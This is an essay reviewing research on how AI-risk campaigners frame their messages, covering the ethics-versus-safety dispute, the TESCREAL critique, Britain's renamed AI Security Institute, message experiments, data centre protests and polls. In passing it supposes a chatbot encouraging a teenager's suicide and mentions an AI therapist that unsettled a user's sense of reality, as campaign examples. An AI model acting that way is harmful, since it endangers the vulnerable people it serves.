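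The researchers identified three main debates. The debate over method is about whether AI should learn from large amounts of data or follow rules that experts write. The debate over mind is about whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a coworker. The debate over morality is mainly about whether to slow down or speed up AI development, and it is the closest of the three to what activists argue about.

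Participants who favoured caution mentioned racial bias, the environmental cost of AI and the power of large technology companies. One compared today's AI companies with the British textile trade, which bought cheap Indian cotton, sold finished cloth back to India and ruined the local industry. Several were disappointed with regulators. Those who favoured speed often treated moral questions as settled or as somebody else's concern. When participants engaged with moral issues, they tended to stress either benefits or risks and seldom weighed the two. One said that words like "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely", which suggests that motivational framing that relies on severity may put some people off.

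Concerns that the AI ethics movement emphasises led some professionals to favour slowing down, which is usually thought of as an AI safety demand. The division between the camps may be sharper among their members than among people who only work in the industry.

Participants found it much harder to say who was responsible for AI's harms. A salesperson described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody accountable for the whole. Some developers said developers were responsible, since only they understood how the data passed through the system. Another participant blamed the people who apply the technology, such as governments that track dissidents. Participants most often blamed the data. One participant had served on a large international organisation's AI ethics committee, which broke up without agreeing on any standard.

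Blaming the data is a failure of diagnostic framing, and it makes a campaigner's job harder. Specific culprits resonated best in Ketelaars's study, and data is intangible. Blaming the data also gives engineers a ready-made counterframe. When an activist tells them that their software discriminates, they are likely to reply that a computer is only as biased as its inputs. Even engineers who aren't hostile to the activist may say this, because they believe it.

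Anthis and colleagues also suggest how a warning can backfire. A campaigner may say that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry strictly. As the message spreads, people repeat the diagnosis but drop the call for regulation, and the warning ends up promoting the technology to investors and entrepreneurs. Their main example is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start the company. Yudkowsky is among the longest-standing advocates of slowing AI down to prevent extinction.

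The idea is plausible, and it gives AI safety groups a reason to put the remedy first. But it rests on a single well-known case, and Altman may have enjoyed crediting a critic. Anthis and colleagues say they did not measure the effects of frames. They interviewed professionals, not activists. Half lived in the United States, all spoke English, and one researcher coded all the interviews. The study shows the views that campaigners' messages meet inside the industry, but not how campaigners themselves frame the issues.

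### The contest over "safety" and "existential"

Much of the competition between the camps concerns the words "existential" and "safety". In November 2023, when Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads this as a challenge to the summit's main framing and a way of asking "safety for whom?"

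Harris kept the force of the word "existential" but applied it to a threat to one person, whereas people concerned about extinction apply it to threats to humanity as a whole. This resembles counterframing, but Harris did not deny that AI could be dangerous or argue against regulation, so it is perhaps better described as a frame dispute among people who all want governments to act.

Wang argues that "safety" works as a boundary object, an idea vague enough for groups to cooperate around without agreeing on what it means. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination among the harms that safe systems must avoid. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, mainly covered mass casualties and huge financial losses. A company could comply with the bill even if its model routinely rejected Black job applicants, as long as the model could never help anyone build a weapon.

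Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and attack the intellectual origins of AI safety. Their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. It argues that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people trying to build AGI.

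According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Jaiswal (2025), the paper bases this conclusion on the writings of leading figures, reporting on projects and funding, and histories of eugenics. It finds that the seven ideologies share roots in transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. They also have overlapping memberships, a preoccupation with IQ, and a belief that technology will bring either utopia or apocalypse. The paper argues that warnings of apocalypse help AGI companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they release unsafe products and avoid responsibility for the results.

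In framing terms, Gebru and Torres attack the credibility of the speakers. That can be effective, but an idea's origins do not show whether it is true, and a machine could escape human control whatever its early theorists believed about IQ. The evidence of shared funding and friendships also does not show what any particular member wants, and Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone working on AGI holds these views. Their account fits AGI companies much better than PauseAI, which wants to stop those companies.

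Their practical argument doesn't depend on the history. They hold that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything, and that developers should therefore build systems with a defined purpose. Many people in AI safety could agree, since they also complain that nobody knows how to make general systems safe.

In *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, Silva (2026) tries to measure what the prevailing definition of safety leaves out. The paper draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he were all of humanity. Silva expected AI safety researchers to define catastrophe in the same way, and stated in advance which results would count against this expectation.

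A language model sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences, held between 2020 and 2025, by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. The contents of the two groups differed sharply:

| What Silva counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety papers that mention harms affecting society directly | 11% (ethics papers: 78%) |
| Safety papers that mention race | 8 of 2,182 |
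| Safety papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities | None |
| Papers focused on race that describe racial harm in safety terms | 3 of 254 |

Silva's definitions explain some of this. Silva assigned each paper to a single category, defining ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. A paper about racist software would normally count as ethics, however much its authors cared about safety. The low number of safety papers that mention race is therefore partly a result of the sorting, as Silva half acknowledges by calling the definitions the main design decision. The definitions less easily explain the growth of safety research, or the finding that people who write about racial harm hardly ever call it a safety problem. The latter finding suggests that both camps observe the boundary.

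The boundary has practical effects. AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them add safeguards or hold back a model, typically weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva notes that racial discrimination would not trigger these steps under most of the frameworks, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

AI safety advocates usually reply by comparing the size of the risks. Silva quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the possibility that digital intelligence will replace people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Wang observes that the question "safety for whom?" may seem irrelevant to someone who thinks all of humanity is in danger, because the answer is everyone.

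Silva responds that slavery and colonialism were catastrophes, so anti-Blackness is catastrophic by any fair standard. The two sides are arguing about severity, one of Benford's four reasons to act, but they measure it differently. Tegmark and Hinton consider how many people could die or lose control of their future, while Silva considers who has already suffered and whose suffering researchers don't count. Evidence about AI alone is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

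Another possible reply is to widen the definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm that AI systems cause. Research on harms like those to the woman in Harris's example and the applicant turned down for a job would then count as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that this conflicts with how many AI safety researchers and organisations talk. A broad definition would also satisfy only some critics, because funders and governments would still have to decide what to do first.

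### A threat frame reaches government

Critics of the existential risk frame think governments have chosen the wrong priorities. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch points out in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of an open letter about existential risk.

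Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, examined the same period in Britain. The release of new generative AI models in late 2022 and early 2023 led to widespread talk of existential threats. Cheung found that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity's public interest. The study uses policy analysis rather than Snow and Benford's theory, but in their terms, a diagnosis had resonated with people who had the power to act on it. In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), Cheung had warned that "the public" is hard to define and that ambiguity about its interests can help legitimise particular uses of technology.

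Britain set up new AI institutions quickly. According to the OECD, a taskforce on the most advanced models worked from April 2023, and the AI Safety Institute followed the November summit. Other parts of British policy changed less. *UK AI Governance at a Crossroads* (Unver and Odusola-Stevenson, 2025) describes a government that still relied on existing regulators in each sector instead of a comprehensive AI law.

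The campaigners also lost control of the frame. In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was "deeply concerned". If Kyle was right, the institute's original name had sounded broader than its work, which Wang's account of "safety" as a boundary object would predict.

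A single case like Cheung's can establish that a threat frame reached government and that policy then changed, but the frame's effect is hard to separate from the effects of ChatGPT's sudden popularity, company lobbying and ministers' wish to host a summit, since all of these arrived within about a year. Britain may also be unusual. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix?*, examines the British summit alongside G7 and OECD initiatives, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* describes political responses to AI that diverged and sometimes contradicted one another. To attribute the British policy change to the frame, researchers would need to compare governments that heard the same warnings in 2023 and reacted differently.

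## Which messages move people to act: experiments and protest turnout

A message about AI may make people more concerned, make them say they are willing to act, or get them to do something, such as sign a petition or join a march. Campaigners want people to act, but researchers mostly measure concern and stated willingness, which a survey can record in a few minutes.

A message that improves people's attitudes often doesn't make them more willing to act or change what they do. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of defending protest rights on around 3,500 British adults. All five made attitudes more positive than an unrelated text did, and three made people more willing to act, but only one changed what they did. That message described protests that had won something, and it raised by two percentage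 points the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP. A message about corporate power improved attitudes most, so a campaigner who measured only attitudes would have chosen it over the message that increased clicks.

### Jobs and children against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out to find which messages about AI would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four.

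Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call it the worst theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic risk, did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

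Three messages are too few to represent a theme well. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average. Without it, mental health scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. A different set of existential risk messages might also have scored higher or lower.

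The method also forces some message to come last. It shows which messages people prefer to others, but not how many people each one would persuade to act, which could be many even for the last message or few even for the first. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group that saw no message, and they did not record whether anyone signed anything.

People can also be wrong about what would move them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a field trial run with the climate group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. Shreedhar says in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* that people had asked for gentle and polite messages, but urgent instructions and pictures of floods close to home worked better. People could also misjudge which messages about AI would move them.

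Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, so the result suited its existing advice. But the authors write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail.

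### Why extinction warnings might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers:

- **Avoidance of death:** reminders of mortality make people defensive, and they dismiss the message or cling to what they already believe.
- **Exponential growth bias:** people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so scenarios of rapidly improving AI feel unrealistic.
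- **Lack of personal reference points:** people engage more readily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They call this reasoning inferential, because it applies findings from other subjects to AI and their survey tested none of the barriers. The third barrier resembles what Benford and Snow call experiential commensurability, the fit between a frame and everyday experience.

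The nuclear disarmament movement only partly fits the theory. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as successful campaigning. They explain that the danger did not seem abstract because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. That supports the third barrier, which concerns abstract dangers, but counts against the first, which implies that a film about mass death should have driven its audience away.

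Other evidence suggests that "personal" may be the wrong word. Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 concerns over AI and found that they worried more about its effects on society than on themselves, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 5. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier experiment with 1,794 people, in which stories with identifiable victims raised concern more. People may need a victim they can picture, even if it is somebody else. But in Trippenbach's survey, plain statements about risks to jobs and children beat emotional stories. The results may differ because the earlier experiment measured only concern.

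### The environment against jobs

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a larger test. In its application on the funding site Manifund, it described a "mobilization gap" in which majorities worry about AI and favour regulation, but few join a campaign. Its preregistered trial, published in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. The 11 arguments included environmental damage, job losses, algorithmic bias, surveillance and human extinction, according to ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, which includes Social Change Lab's own account of the trial.

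Warnings about environmental damage increased people's willingness to act the most, reportedly scoring 100 on the trial's index, compared with 58 for job loss and 14 for extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each harm relative to the highest-scoring one. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that an extinction warning would move 14% of people. Over a quarter of participants reportedly signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial, but the index ranks the harms by willingness to act, not by signatures.

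The two studies have consistent findings on extinction. They can't be compared on the environment, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test it. Their findings on jobs do seem to conflict. The difference between the countries may explain part of this, since Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the strength of the jobs messages partly to American worries about living costs. Another possible reason comes from their focus groups, where participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A jobs message can therefore outperform other messages in a comparison without moving people to protest, because it raises a serious problem but offers no remedy that people can pursue together.

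Worry about AI's effect on jobs is common in Britain. A 2026 King's College London survey, reported in Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*, found that most people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. Social Change Lab says job loss is also the harm people mention most without prompting. Campaigners who relied on either finding would probably overestimate turnout at a protest about job losses.

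Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in the trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. This fits Ketelaars's finding that frames blaming a specific culprit resonate more, because it is easier to be angry with a company than with a race between companies. But people who are ready to act may also be quicker to get angry, so the association does not prove that making people angrier would produce more action. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* analysed about 1.3 million posts linking to 24,785 petitions. Posts expressing outrage spread further, which brought in signatures, but among petitions that spread equally far, outrage was associated with fewer signatures.

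Social Change Lab also has a stake in the result. Its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, which has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, but it does not stop them from writing a more persuasive text about one harm than another.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

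Many people in AI ethics have a different objection to extinction warnings. They argue that the warnings distract from present harms. If so, an effective warning would be worse than one people ignore, because it would distract more people.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this claim in 2025 by showing about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain different accounts of AI and measuring their concern. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that accounts of future catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. The university's summary, SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), reports that most people worried far more about bias, misinformation and job losses than about distant threats.

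This is good evidence against one version of the claim, that a person who starts to worry about extinction stops worrying about bias. But although a person can worry about both, a foundation with a fixed budget has to spend less on something else to fund a new programme. Press coverage and parliamentary time are limited in the same way. Critics of the AI safety movement mostly object to how institutions set priorities, which an experiment on individuals cannot test. The British government, for instance, renamed its AI Safety Institute and dropped bias from its work, which did not require the public to care less about bias.

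Competition is probably sharpest over money. In *AI in on the march. Is the the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) estimate that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. To test the distraction claim properly, researchers would have to track grants, news coverage and legislative time before and after a prominent warning.

### Explaining how AI works

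The FrameWorks Institute, a US organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that Americans tend to see AI either as inevitable progress or as an unstoppable threat. Both views leave out the people who design and use it. Someone who holds either view has little reason to join a campaign, because they think nothing they do could change the outcome.

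The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends that advocates distinguish AI from human intelligence, explain people's role at every stage from data to use, and give real examples of harm to communities, especially marginalised ones. The aim is to have audiences see regulation as a matter of social justice that they can influence. Anthis and colleagues found that AI professionals most often blamed the data for AI's harms. The advice could help with this problem, because explaining that people chose the data gives audiences somebody to hold responsible.

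The recommendations draw on short interviews, group discussions and survey experiments that FrameWorks Institute conducted with 8,255 people in total between December 2022 and August 2024. Although the report is from 2026, its evidence is older than Trippenbach's. The benefits it describes concern how people think about AI, and understanding AI better may not make someone more likely to attend a meeting.

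### Marches, data centres and members of parliament

Behaviour outside the laboratory seems at first to support the experiments. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Opposition to the data centres that AI companies rely on is much larger. According to Waging Nonviolence (2026), the monitoring group Data Center Watch found that local opposition stalled or defeated projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. ZNetwork reports that more than 500 organisations from 47 states have joined a national coalition, and that Seattle residents sent the city council over 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium.

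The data centre campaigns are strong because there are so many of them, not because single events are always larger. One reason there are so many is that companies want to build in so many places. A Time report quoted in the blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an anti-data-centre gathering in Richmond, Virginia, in the same month as PauseAI's London march. Nearly 200 people came, fewer than PauseAI attracted.

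The two campaigns differ in much more than framing, so comparing them does not show that a frame about water and electricity works better than one about extinction. Residents near a data centre have a direct stake. Fortune (2025) describes diesel exhaust, higher energy costs and noise that people can hear inside their homes. Residents can also take their complaint to a council that has the power to refuse a building permit, whereas no council can stop the race to build superintelligence. An opinion piece in Common Dreams attributes the data centre movement's power to its tangible target and to local governments that can act on residents' demands.

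The AI frame may matter little, since campaigners in the Dutch town of Zeewolde successfully opposed a data centre without warning about AI. Meta proposed the data centre in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. Residents, farmers and Extinction Rebellion activists objected to its size, to two years of secret negotiations and to giving scarce renewable energy to a foreign company. The council approved the project anyway. Opponents then won control of the council in local elections, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and Meta gave up in July 2022.

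Projects sometimes halt for reasons other than campaigning. Irish campaigners spent years seeking a moratorium on data centres, but the grid operator brought one about in 2021 when it stopped issuing connections because it feared blackouts around Dublin. The moratorium lapsed in December 2025.

Organisation and money affect turnout too. Before its London march, Pull The Plug offered bus seats for whatever people could pay, and cheap transport can raise turnout regardless of the message. PauseAI, by contrast, was short of money. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* asked how it was telling volunteers that it had funds only until October. To isolate the effect of framing, researchers would need a trial like the Facebook one, with the same organisers sending different messages to people chosen at random and counting who comes.

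The extinction frame has had more success with politicians. ControlAI, with three full-time staff, reportedly persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Parliamentarians can act on national or global problems, and ControlAI can answer their objections in private meetings, which is impossible with a leaflet. Signing a statement is also much less politically risky than voting against the government. Still, the frame may work well on legislators even if it does not draw many people to protests.

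### Whether to broaden the movement

Campaigners disagree about how to use this evidence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the AI safety movement's traditional behind-the-scenes work an "inside game", and Transformer has since argued for a broad public coalition.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain how such a coalition might reduce catastrophic risks. If parents campaigned after a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide, legislators could require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose legal liability and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy. They accept that the process might stall at age limits for chatbots, and that opponents might dismiss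 the campaign as a moral panic.

PauseAI's organisers prefer to keep extinction at the centre of their message, partly because they see a precise demand as protection against cooptation. The data centre campaigns suggest another reason to do so, since people may stop protesting once their own grievance is resolved. In Uruguay, campaigners discovered that a planned Google data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google then went ahead with a smaller project that did not use water cooling. This was a gain for people worried about water, but it did nothing to slow the development of AI.

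In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht goes further and argues against any attempt to create a popular movement for AI safety, warning that the field is "summoning spirits it cannot control". The risk is greater for a broad movement, because most of its members would have joined for reasons other than AI safety. But data centre opponents are already organised, and AI safety advocates would not change that by staying away. Their practical choice is whether to join those campaigns and argue for stronger demands.

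WeMove Europe has tried to avoid choosing between familiar and unfamiliar harms. Its petition opens with livelihoods and personal data, then asks the European Union to make companies prove their most powerful systems safe before building them. This is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, because people who are worried about a familiar harm also support, by signing, a rule that would cover unfamiliar ones.

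### What later polls add

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of US respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). This need not contradict the experiments, because the poll measured something different. The pollsters raised the subject themselves and asked only whether AI "could" threaten survival, and the 73% includes people who were only somewhat concerned. Respondents did not have to choose between extinction and jobs as concerns, or act on either.

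When people rank problems without a prompt, AI comes much lower. In Seismic's 2025 survey, respondents put it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People can be sincerely concerned about extinction when a pollster asks but rarely think about it otherwise. The poll still weakens the idea that most people refuse to consider the danger at all.

Percentages from different polls are hard to compare. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from before November 2025 in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. The rise to 73% could reflect a change in opinion, but the questions came from different pollsters and were about different dangers, losing control of AI and AI threatening human survival.

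Questions about something concrete produce stronger answers. In a 2026 Gallup survey described by ZNetwork, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Respondents most often gave environmental reasons, in line with Social Change Lab's trial. But Gallup asked about a building nearby, so its figure reflects views on living near a large industrial site as well as views on AI.

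Opinion may also have moved since the experiments. In Britain, RAi UK reported from a survey of 2,055 adults in June 2026 that people were becoming more cautious about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that extinction warnings fail partly because nothing like an AI takeover has ever happened. Campaigners can now cite incidents like those in WeMove Europe's petition, but nobody has yet repeated the message tests to see whether extinction still ranks last.
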